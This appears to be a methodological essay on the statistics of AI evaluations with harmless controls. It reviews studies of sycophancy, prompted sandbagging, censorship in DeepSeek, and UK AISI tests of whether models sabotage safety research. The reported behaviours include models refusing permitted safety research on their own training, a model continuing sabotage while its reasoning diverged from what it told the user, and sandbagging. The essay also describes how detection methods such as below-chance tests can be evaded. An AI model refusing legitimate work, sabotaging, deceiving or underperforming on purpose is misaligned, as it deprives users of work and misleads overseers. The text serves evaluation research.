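When the evaluator subtracts independent scores, their squared standard errors add up. A drop combines two scores and a difference of two drops combines four:

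standard error of one drop = √2 × 2.05 ≈ 2.9 points

standard error of the differential = √4 × 2.05 ≈ 4.1 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a differential of 4 points would have an interval from about −4 to 12. Bringing the standard error back to 2.9 points takes 1,000 questions in each of the four cells, or 4,000 runs, compared with 1,000 runs for the single drop. In the cue design the shared baseline cancels, so only two scores are compared, and 500 items in each condition give a standard error of 2.9 points.

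Testing each drop separately can suggest a topic effect that the data don't support. Suppose the sensitive score falls by 7 points (p = 0.016) and the harmless score by 4 (p = 0.17). Only the first drop is significant at the 5% level, but the differential between them is 3 points with a standard error of 4.1 (p is about 0.46). Chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

Gelman (2005), in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gave an example of two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second is far from it, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of 14.1, so it is not significant. Gelman and Hal Stern made the same point for statisticians in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

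Professional researchers often make this mistake. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. The error was possible in 157 of them, of which 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 did not. The conclusions of those 79 weren't necessarily wrong, and in about a third of them Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant.

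Two drops can both be significant and still differ significantly from each other. If the sensitive score drops by 20 points and the harmless score by 8, both drops are significant, but so is the 12-point difference between them (p = 0.003).

The choice of measure also affects the test. With 500 separate questions in each cell, the differential in the 80/64 and 60/48 example has a p-value of 0.34 in points and 0.09 on the odds scale. An evaluator who tries several measures and reports the one with the lowest p-value will find topic effects too often. The two share measures have no equally simple formula, but the evaluator can use the bootstrap, which means drawing questions at random with replacement, recalculating the measure, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much it varies.

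### Pairing the same items

The standard errors above treat every score as if it came from different questions. When the same items appear in both conditions, the evaluator can subtract the scores item by item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever it is practicable, because scores on the same questions usually rise and fall together. If *r* is the correlation between the item scores in conditions A and B, then

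SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose a cue test has 500 tasks, and the model solves 74% with the harmless line and 70% with the sensitive one:

| | Solved with the sensitive line | Failed with the sensitive line |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the harmless line | 325 | 45 |
| Failed with the harmless line | 25 | 105 |

The 430 tasks with the same result under both lines don't contribute to the differential, which is (45 − 25) ÷ 500 = 4 points. Its standard error is

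√(45 + 25 − 20² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 0.0166, or about 1.7 points

That gives a p-value of 0.016. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the p-value 0.16.

When the two question sets are separate, the evaluator can pair each question's scores before and after the change, but can pair scores across the sets only if the questions were matched. If the before and after scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing lowers the standard error of each drop from 2.9 to 2.05 points and the standard error of the differential from 4.1 to 2.9. The evaluator then needs half as many questions for the same precision.

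When scores are paired, a chart should show each drop, or the differential itself, with its own error bar. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from error bars on the separate scores whether a paired difference is significant, because those bars ignore the correlation between the scores.

### Why repeated runs are not extra items

Running 100 tasks five times produces 500 responses, but they still cover only 100 tasks. Miller separates the variation between questions from the randomness in the model's answers:

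variance of the average score = (variance between questions + random variance ÷ runs per question) ÷ number of questions

Repeated runs reduce only the random part of the variance. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the random variance is 1/6. With 100 questions and five runs of each, the standard error is 3.4 points, and more runs could not reduce it below 2.9. Treating the 500 responses as independent would wrongly give 2.2.

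Repeated runs are more useful for a paired differential, because differences in difficulty largely cancel. The remaining variation between items comes from how much the topic affects each one. The evaluator averages each item's runs within each condition, subtracts, and treats the result as one observation.

Paraphrases of one question, or several questions about one event, cause a similar problem. If the model knows little about a particular protest, it may fail all ten questions about it. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up the deviations within each group of related questions before squaring the total, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34, compared with 0.44 without clustering.

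*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling questions together with all their versions. It also cites Messing's 2026 finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. None of these calculations accounts for the choice of cue, so the evaluator still needs the reference distribution of harmless lines.

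Miller advises against reducing noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. A temperature of zero can also distort a differential. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions in one word, and the sensitive line lowers its chance of a correct answer from 55% to 48% on one question and from 95% to 60% on another. At temperature zero the model always picks the more probable word, so the first answer changes from right to wrong, while the second stays right despite its much larger drop.

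### How many items to run

The evaluator can calculate the necessary number of items before the test. Miller's formula, applied to a paired cue test with one run per item, is

*n* = 7.85 × variance of the item differences ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest differential the test should detect, as a fraction. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The variance of the item differences was about 0.14 in the 500-task test. At that variance, detecting a differential of 4 points takes roughly 690 items, and detecting 2 points takes about 2,700. With 100 items, as in the coding test at the start, the smallest differential the evaluator would detect 80% of the time is about 10 points.

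Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That example uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences, but his stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730. The advice remains reasonable for comparing two scores, but comparing two drops with separate question sets takes more questions. If the item-by-item drops in each set also have a variance of 0.14, detecting a differential of 4 points takes about 1,370 questions in each set.

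The variance differs between models and has to be estimated from a pilot run or earlier data. The Python library *evalci* (2026) estimates the number of items needed to detect a given difference and computes clustered standard errors. It can also correct p-values when an evaluator makes many comparisons, such as testing a long list of topics.

### Showing that there is no differential

Suppose the coding test gives a differential of 2 points on 100 tasks, with a paired standard error of 3.7. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to 9 points. The result isn't significant, but the interval includes a topic effect of 8 points, so the evaluator can't report that the topic makes no difference.

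An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the smallest differential that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks that it lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

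For example, a differential of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.7 has a 90% interval from about −2.3 to 3.3. With a margin of 4 points, the evaluator can claim that any differential is too small to matter. With a margin of 3 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends above 3.

A margin chosen after the results proves nothing, because the evaluator can always pick one wide enough to contain the interval. The evaluator can base the margin on consequences, such as how many extra faulty programs a customer would tolerate. The variation among harmless prompts is also a useful guide. In the invented reference distribution, the 20 harmless lines had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a margin of 1 point would require the sensitive and harmless lines to agree more closely than most harmless lines agree with one another.

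Narrower margins require more items. If the true differential is zero and the variance of the item differences is 0.14, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,330 items for a margin of 3 points and 3,000 for a margin of 2.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adopts equivalence tests from earlier work on whether making models cheaper to run changes the quality of their output. That work fixed its margins in advance and checked the test in two ways. The first check compared two samples from the same model, where any difference had to be noise. The second used changes with a known effect to confirm that the test could detect them. For a topic test, the evaluator could run the beekeeper line twice and compare the results, then add a line that certainly lowers the score, such as an instruction to leave out all error handling. If the test doesn't detect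 that drop either, its failure to find a topic effect is very weak evidence that there is none.

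## What evaluations with a harmless control have found

A few published evaluations have compared a sensitive condition with a harmless control. In some, both scores change by about the same amount. In others, only the sensitive score changes, or the control score also changes but by less. The conditions are rarely matched as closely as the exile and beekeeper lines, so each result depends on what else differed between them.

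### Both conditions move together

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 38 languages with six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. The prompts covered 17 neutral topics, such as technology and entertainment, 12 controversial ones, such as immigration, and 4 safety-critical ones, such as illegal activities and substance use. Each topic had 150 prompts in every language, for a total of 188,100 prompts per model.

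The researchers supplied two fixed replies to each prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and checked which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token. The models did not generate any text. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the agreeing reply had the higher probability per token.

Qwen 2.5 7B had a rate of 26.3% in the 19 languages with the most training data and 45.2% in five languages with almost none, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The gap was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 points on neutral topics such as entertainment. The model became much more agreeable about both, so only 1.6 points could come from the danger of the topic. An evaluator who had tested only the safety-critical topics could have attributed all 19.8 points to Qwen's safeguards on crime and drugs breaking down in unfamiliar languages.

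| Model | Gap on safety-critical topics | Gap on neutral topics | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8 | 18.2 | 1.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 14.2 | 17.9 | −3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.8 | 29.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.7 | 12.7 | 1.0 |
| Sarvam-M | 40.9 | 34.6 | 6.3 |

Shah and colleagues describe the gaps as practically identical whatever the topic. That fits four of the models well, but Aya Expanse and Sarvam-M have larger differentials, in opposite directions. The uncertainty in these differentials is probably large, because the languages share the same 600 safety-critical prompts and only five languages are unfamiliar. Both differentials would be clearly significant if every prompt in every language counted as an independent observation, but that assumption gives a standard error of only about 1 point, which is probably much too small. Sarvam-M's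 6.3 points could be a real topic effect or something peculiar to the four topics.

A differential near zero isn't reassuring here. The researchers had reasoned that the gap would be smaller on dangerous topics if safety training carried over to other languages, and it was no smaller. But a model with the same gap on both kinds of prompt could still agree with dangerous prompts less often than with neutral ones in every language.

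Guessing could also raise the rates in both conditions. A model that understood no Lao would choose between the two replies roughly at random, which gives a sycophancy rate of about 50%. In the five unfamiliar languages, the six models' overall rates range from 35% to 57%, so some of the rise may come from guessing. But several models agreed with more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages like Khmer and Lao, which guessing can't explain unless the agreeing replies also happened to use more probable words. As another control, the evaluator could give the models plain factual questions in the same languages, each with one true and one false reply, and see whether their accuracy also falls towards 50%.

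### Only the sensitive condition moves

Two cases from earlier sections fit this pattern. Models gave malicious users less detailed medical advice than they gave harmless users, and Fable 5 blocked ordinary biology questions but no philosophy questions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a third case while looking for something else.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 called Opus 4.5 Preview. Another language model simulated the user and the output of the assistant's tools. In the safety-relevant tasks, the research aimed to change a model's values, reduce its self-preservation or stop it from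 mistakenly reporting wrongdoing. In the general tasks, it aimed at better mathematics, better software tests or fewer errors in using tools.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. A language-model grader flagged a few transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused the safety-relevant tasks but refused the general ones much less often. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had much lower refusal rates on all tasks.

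The main results come from five sets of scenarios:

| Set | Goal of the research | Research could replace the tested model | Simulated user told to look for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Research | Safety-relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Safety Research, No Threat | Safety-relevant | No | Yes |
| General Research | General | Yes | Yes |
| General Research, No Pressure | General | Yes | No |
| General Research, No Pressure, No Threat | General | No | No |

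Safety Research and General Research are the matched pair, because only the goal differs. Souly and colleagues added the "No Pressure" sets after noticing that models also refused some of the general tasks. The model playing the user had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a dubious one. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping them learn. In the "No Pressure" sets, which removed those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer general tasks, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more. Comparing Safety Research with a "No Pressure" set of general tasks would change both the goal and the user model's instructions.

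Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused to help with research on their own training, saying they should not take part in it. The "No Threat" sets ruled out this explanation, because the overall refusal rate stayed about the same when the research concerned a different model. The refusals depended more on the goal of the research than on whose training it was.

The comparison between models is weaker than the comparison between tasks. The researchers designed the safety-relevant goals to provoke unusual behaviour, based on how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 Preview had reacted. Those two models' high refusal rates are therefore partly a result of how the goals were chosen. GPT-5 might refuse just as often if someone searched as hard for research goals that it refuses to work on.

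Readers cannot calculate the differential because Souly and colleagues plot the refusal rates by type of task in a bar chart and do not print the numbers. The difference is plainly large for two models, but a table with the number of runs and refusals in each set would have let others compute an interval. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a short summary for a wider audience, reports that the two models frequently refused certain safety research tasks but omits the control result, which is that they refused general research less often. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably wonder whether these models refuse research work in general.

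UK AISI later tested four newer Claude models on a larger set of 297 scenarios. According to *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage, and Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 Preview had refusal rates close to zero. A harmless control could not change the refusal result much, because these two models hardly ever refused. The drop in refusals from the earlier models is harder to interpret, because the test also changed. The newer models had to complete every task without human intervention, whereas many of the earlier scenarios involved a conversation with a user. This difference may account for part of the drop.

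Kirk, Souly and colleagues also report that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. This could be a soft refusal, or the tasks could just be long and difficult. If the models leave general research tasks of the same length unfinished just as often, reluctance to do safety research is a poor explanation.

The newer evaluation also placed models in the middle of a task where the earlier reasoning and actions had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7 Preview. Language models tend to carry on with whatever is already in their context, which may explain some of these cases. As a control, an evaluator could start other tasks with a plan that is equally bad but innocent, such as a clumsy way of organising the data, and see how often the model follows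 it. But this tendency alone doesn't easily explain why, in 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it told the user.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) matches such tasks more closely. It has 141 prompts about biological research in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the framing of the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful work). It also includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse. Prompts like these would help interpret the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview, because a refusal rate near zero on legitimate research could mean that a model has good judgement or that it refuses almost nothing.

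### The control moves a little

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, told models to treat the two kinds of task differently, unlike the sycophancy and sabotage studies. They instructed models to give wrong answers to questions whose correct answers might help someone build weapons or commit cybercrime, and to answer everything else normally. The sensitive set was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The controls were MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models tested, lost 4 points on one control and 7 on the other, so the instruction also somewhat lowered scores on questions it wasn't meant to affect.

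A recent replication tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini on 3,663 WMDP questions, with 13,937 MMLU questions and 1,140 CommonsenseQA questions as controls. GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell by more than 25 points on both biology and chemistry and by 8 points on cybersecurity, compared with 4 points on MMLU and 1 point on CommonsenseQA.

The choice of control hardly matters for biology and chemistry, where the differential is more than 20 points either way. It matters a great deal for cybersecurity, where the differential is 7 points against CommonsenseQA but only 4 against MMLU. The 4-point differential is probably still not due to chance, since its standard error is at most about 1.7 points if the questions are independent.

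MMLU may be the worse control here, even though it resembles WMDP more closely. Its 57 subjects include virology, college chemistry and computer security, and a model that follows the instruction cautiously might deliberately answer some of those questions wrongly. MMLU would then include some of the topic being tested, as the Tibetan line did. Scoring MMLU again without those subjects would show whether this happened. If the 4-point drop remains in history and philosophy, the instruction distracts the model in general, and subtracting the drop is right.

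Sonnet 5's drop in score may be less selective than it looks. Its score fell by 31 points on chemistry, 7 on cybersecurity and 3 on biology, with almost no change on the controls. These scores exclude refusals, and Sonnet 5 refused more than half of the biology questions, so the 3-point drop covers only a minority of them, perhaps those that seemed least dangerous. Refusal rates also varied with the instruction, so the scores before and after may cover different questions. GPT-5.4 Mini left only one WMDP question unanswered, which makes its biology result much easier to trust.

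The pattern shows that models can underperform selectively when told to, but not whether they do so without being told. In a topic test, the instruction to underperform could serve the same purpose as the order to leave out error handling, with the advantage of mainly lowering the score on the hazardous questions. A 25-point drop on those questions would show only that the test can detect large effects, so checking for smaller ones would require a weaker instruction.

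### A label with no harmless counterpart

*Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes an attempt to build a harmless version of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. The models had to rewrite each harmful request, with its context, as a safe text of similar length and technical level. The experiment ran the same 100 items three times on each of four models and compared refusals with and without the phrase "for AI safety research".

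The phrase increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, completed the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial or degraded answers, which would not show up in a count of refusals alone.

The baseline here is the plain task, and the description of the experiment mentions no matched control, such as the label "for linguistics research". Without one, the results support a claim about the effect of the phrase but not about the effect of AI safety as a topic. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 requests without a label and 20 with the safety label. If it also refuses 18 with the linguistics label, mentioning any research purpose causes most of the increase, perhaps because people who want harmful material often say it is for research. If it refuses 6 with the linguistics label, the words "AI safety" are a much better explanation.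 Testing the label "road safety research" would then help show whether the model reacts to AI or to the word "safety".

Some evidence from cybersecurity makes the first explanation plausible. Scale Labs studied requests for help from people defending computer systems and found that a model refused 11.2% of requests with neutral terms and 30.5% of those with terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". The refusal rate was higher still, at 50%, when the request also claimed authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team.

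But these were different requests from people in different situations, so the comparison shows only an association. Defenders may mention their authorisation mainly when they ask for something that sounds dangerous. The model refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening and none about log analysis, but those are also different tasks. Isolating the effect of the claim would require a cue design.

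UK AISI's matched tasks support the claim that Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 objected to particular research goals. The broader claim that models dislike AI safety research doesn't follow from combining the label experiment with the first UK AISI evaluation. The label experiment adds little evidence until someone tries another label, and its models are now old. Even without that control, a researcher using one of the two models that refused more in the label experiment could leave the label out.

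### A baseline of 20 topics

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), an audit of DeepSeek's political answers, has a harmless control group, but it is small and poorly matched. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored, and on 20 baseline topics that had nothing to do with China.

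The model gave no answer on 12 of the 646 topics. On another 72, its visible reasoning mentioned at least one of the topic's keywords, but its answer contained none of them. That makes 84 suppressed answers, or 13%. There were none among the 20 baseline topics.

Finding no suppressed answers among the 20 baseline topics is not decisive. If suppression were equally common in both groups, a random 20 of the 666 topics would still contain no suppressed answers about 6% of the time. The baseline result is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Qiu and colleagues found stronger statistical support for a difference in another measure, the share of topic words in the model's reasoning that also appeared in its answer. This share was significantly lower for sensitive topics, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for general themes (p = 0.029).

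Even a significant difference could have a cause other than the sensitivity of the topics, because the two groups of prompts differ in other ways. The sensitive prompts asked about a "social issue in China", while the baseline prompts left out "in China". The baseline topics include the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the 9/11 attacks and global warming, which must have appeared very often in the model's training data. Many of the censored stories are probably far more obscure, and a model that has seen little about an event may drift off topic. But the baseline also includes the US Capitol riot, the killing of George Floyd and internet censorship in Iran, so a general reluctance to discuss grave or political matters is a less likely explanation.

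The best control in the study may be one that the researchers did not plan. They sorted the censored topics into 12 groups, and two of them, technology and science (22 topics) and environment and rural issues (15 topics), had no suppressed answers. The prompts in these two groups also contained "in China", and their topics came from the same archive as the others, so neither the phrase nor the origin of the topic is enough to cause suppression. Groups about legal institutions, politics and history had the highest rates, which fits a reaction to political content. However, picking out the two lowest of 12 groups after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, and 37 topics is a small sample.

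One of those two groups, environment and rural issues, is a reasonable control for missing answers but a doubtful one for subtler changes. Qiu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared the resulting answer with DeepSeek-R1's own. The two answers were significantly less similar on environment and rural issues than on the baseline topics, even though DeepSeek-R1 had suppressed nothing outright.

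A better baseline would contain a few hundred uncensored Chinese news stories from the same period, with "in China" in every prompt. The evaluator could check that they were about as widely reported as the censored stories. Another set could cover protests and scandals in other countries, with the country named in each prompt. The audit described earlier, which compared 100 questions sensitive in China with 100 sensitive in the United States, came closer to this. Even a well-matched baseline would apply only to political answers, where the topic is part of the task, and not to the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes when a prompt merely mentions a sensitive group.

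In this small set of studies, the harmless control overturned the obvious conclusion once, in the sycophancy study. In the sandbagging replication, the large effects remained, but one of the smaller ones halved when MMLU was the control. The results still supported the topic explanation in the first UK AISI evaluation and, with weaker evidence, in the DeepSeek audit. These studies are not a systematic sample, so the count can't show how often topic claims would fail with a control added.

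## From a differential to a cause

Suppose the model writes worse code for Uyghur exiles than for any harmless group, in every wording and again on a second run. The evaluator can then say that the topic lowers the score, but several mechanisms could explain the differential.

| Mechanism | How it would lower the score | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The model gives thinner answers to requests that resemble ones it learned to decline | The losses are mostly omissions, and they shrink in a version of the model trained not to refuse |
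| Missing knowledge | The developer filtered the topic out of the training data or removed it afterwards | The model answers well when the prompt supplies the facts |
| Learned associations | In the training data, text about the group seldom appears near good code | The model shows the same differential before any training to refuse or follow instructions |
| Inference about the user | The model guesses that this user wants something shorter or simpler | The differential disappears when both prompts say exactly what the user wants |
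| Sandbagging | The model could give a better answer and deliberately doesn't | The model picks correct answers less often than a guesser would |

The design of the test already rules some of these explanations in or out. Missing knowledge can't easily explain a differential in the cue design, because the model can do the same coding tasks when the line mentions beekeepers. When the test uses separate question sets, missing knowledge is one of the first explanations to check.

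*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows why supplying the facts is a useful check. The researchers trained models from scratch on data without texts about dual-use biology. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment techniques can also serve censors, makes the same distinction. A model can't produce information that was absent from its original training unless later training or the prompt provides it.

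The speed of relearning is a less reliable sign. O'Brien and Casper's team found that safeguards added after training usually give way within a few hundred steps of further training, so a quick recovery might suggest that the knowledge was suppressed rather than missing. But in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that their largest model trained on filtered data needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A version that had also gone through unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, needed 0.15 million. The two studies measured recovery differently, and a model may get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style. An evaluator who uses this sign should measure recovery on the test questions.

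Evidence for an inference about the user can be weak even when the experiment is well designed. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same kinds of maths problem with a promise of praise either for caution or for confident, concise answers. At the higher reasoning setting, the model was right in 19 of 24 runs when caution was to be praised and 16 of 24 when confidence and concision were. At the medium setting, it was right in 15 of 24 runs under both conditions. The three-run gap at the higher setting could easily be due to chance.

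Sandbagging is the most serious claim in the table. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that researchers have seen models deliberately underperform without an explicit instruction, but only in controlled settings. Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't settle the question. In *Did you lie?* (2026), two ordinary Llama models were asked 11 questions about sandbagging, such as whether they had been trained to underperform on certain evaluations. One falsely answered yes to 3 of them and the other to 6, while three other ordinary models answered all 11 correctly. A yes is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging until the evaluator has put the same questions to models that aren't sandbagging.

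### Scoring worse than a guesser

Forensic neuropsychologists have a test for people who pretend not to know something. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who feigned an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set in all of more than 10 trials. A person who couldn't tell would get 10 in a row wrong about 0.1% of the time.

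The same reasoning works for a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options, a model that knows none of the answers should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3

A score of 12 is three standard deviations below the score expected from guessing, and a guesser would score 12 or less only about once in 1,000 tests. The natural explanation is that the model can recognise many of the right answers and avoids them. The clinical review *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a score significantly below chance as the defining sign of malingering.

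But a model can score below chance for innocent reasons. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, notes that technical or procedural errors can also cause such scores. If the answer key in an AI evaluation is off by one letter throughout, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly will score about 7. On sensitive topics, if one option on each question is the government's version of events, a model that learned that version will keep choosing it and may score well below chance without hiding anything. The evaluator should look at which wrong options the model picks.

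The test also misses many people who are feigning. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which the test caught 40–60% of feigners and cleared about 95% of genuine cases. Around 45–50% of the feigners deliberately mixed right and wrong answers to score near chance. A model that scores 25 out of 100 may be doing the same.

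The test can't detect smaller losses. A model that knows 74 of 100 answers and deliberately misses 13 of them scores 61, which is still well above chance. How the errors relate to difficulty may be more informative. Orthey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people feigning cognitive problems did worse than chance on easy questions and moved closer to chance on hard ones. Honest scores normally start high and fall as the questions get harder.

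### A preference for the letter E

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the below-chance test to three small models told to underperform. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so a guesser would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. They could avoid right answers, since their economics scores fell to 2.4% and 3.0% when they were instructed to pick the option least likely to be correct. Llama-3-8B followed the instruction to underperform, and its physics score fell from 27.4% to 16.6%, but 58% of its answers were E or F.

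This could mean that the model was favouring those letters, or that the benchmark tended to put tempting wrong answers there. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), distinguished these explanations by rotating the options on each question by a random number of places. Llama chose E on 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it, although the text at E had changed every time. When the correct answer was at E, the model got 72.1% right, compared with 38.0% when answering honestly. When the correct answer was at A, it got 4.3% right.

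As in the sycophancy study, a control changed the interpretation. Without the rotation, the lower score looks like concealed knowledge, but the rotation suggests that much of the loss came from a tendency to choose certain positions. The rotation didn't affect honest scores, and Qwen, which again didn't follow the instruction, showed no shift towards particular letters.

The 4.3% shows why the below-chance test needs correct answers spread evenly over the positions. If most of them had been at A, Llama would have scored well below chance, and the evaluator would have inferred that it was avoiding answers it knew.

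Position isn't the whole explanation either. Cacioli had decided in advance to call the behaviour position-tracking only if Llama kept the same letter on more than half of the questions after rotation, and it did so on 37.3%. On another 19.7%, its choice followed the answer text to its new letter. A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), checked whether models told to underperform still did better on questions that are normally easy for them. Llama-3-8B did, so the content of the questions still affected its answers to some extent. But when the instruction was to work out the right answer and then avoid it, the model chose I on 99.9% of questions, and the link between easiness and accuracy practically vanished. Its score was 9.9%, about what chance would produce.

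For a topic test, the evaluator can rotate the options in both conditions and compare how often the model picks each letter. If the model picks E much more often on the sensitive questions than on the harmless ones, it has partly stopped answering them. The reason may still be confusion rather than intent, since nobody knows how often other difficult or stressful prompts have this effect. Cacioli's results all come from small models given explicit instructions, and a more capable model might avoid right answers without favouring a letter.

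### Recovering a hidden ability

An evaluator can also try to restore the lost performance. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied models built to sandbag. They recovered most of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, so the models must have had the ability all along.

Another method is to train the model on very little data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. A second team had to find those two. For each test, it trained the suspect models repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. One example can't teach a model hundreds of facts, so a large gain suggests that the ability was already there.

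The training restored the hidden performance of both models, although the team ran out of time during the contest and tried it on the second model only afterward. But two models that hid nothing also gained 10 points, one on a science test and the other on a reasoning test. The model that improved on the reasoning test gained the same 10 points there after training on a coding example. The team classified only two of the five models correctly.

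The size of the gain can also be misleading. Oak, one of the sandbagging models, gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, but the password raised its score by 13. An evaluator who took the whole gain as hidden ability would have estimated nearly three times the real amount.

Elicitation therefore needs its own control. In the earlier question-set example, the model scored 61% on the sensitive questions and 73% on the harmless ones with the added instruction. Suppose the evaluator then trains the model on one correct answer about the sensitive topic, and the scores rise to 73% and 81%. The score on the harmless questions rose 8 points, so only 4 of the 12 points gained on the sensitive questions could be specific to the topic.

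The evaluator should also train a separate copy of the model on a harmless example. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on examples from other tests barely raised its scores there. Cedar, the other sandbagging model, underperformed on many tests, and training it on an example from any one of them except tic-tac-toe also raised its scores on others. A model that sandbags on only one topic should behave like Oak: its score should recover after training on an example from that topic but not after training on a harmless one.

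If training fails to restore the score, the ability may still be there. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but the hidden performance didn't return, and most scores fell. A score can also recover for an uninteresting reason. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, training restored the scores of models instructed to sandbag by damaging their general ability to follow instructions.

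### When the topic affects the control

Whatever suppresses the sensitive topic may also affect the harmless one, and subtracting the control would then remove part of the effect. Glarou and Jaggi could measure how much, because they knew which subject they had suppressed. They targeted medicine in three ways and measured the damage to medicine, biology and general knowledge. The figures are for their largest model and give the rise in its loss on the correct answers, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. A higher loss means that the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability.

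| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Medicine minus biology | Medicine minus general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering medical texts | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
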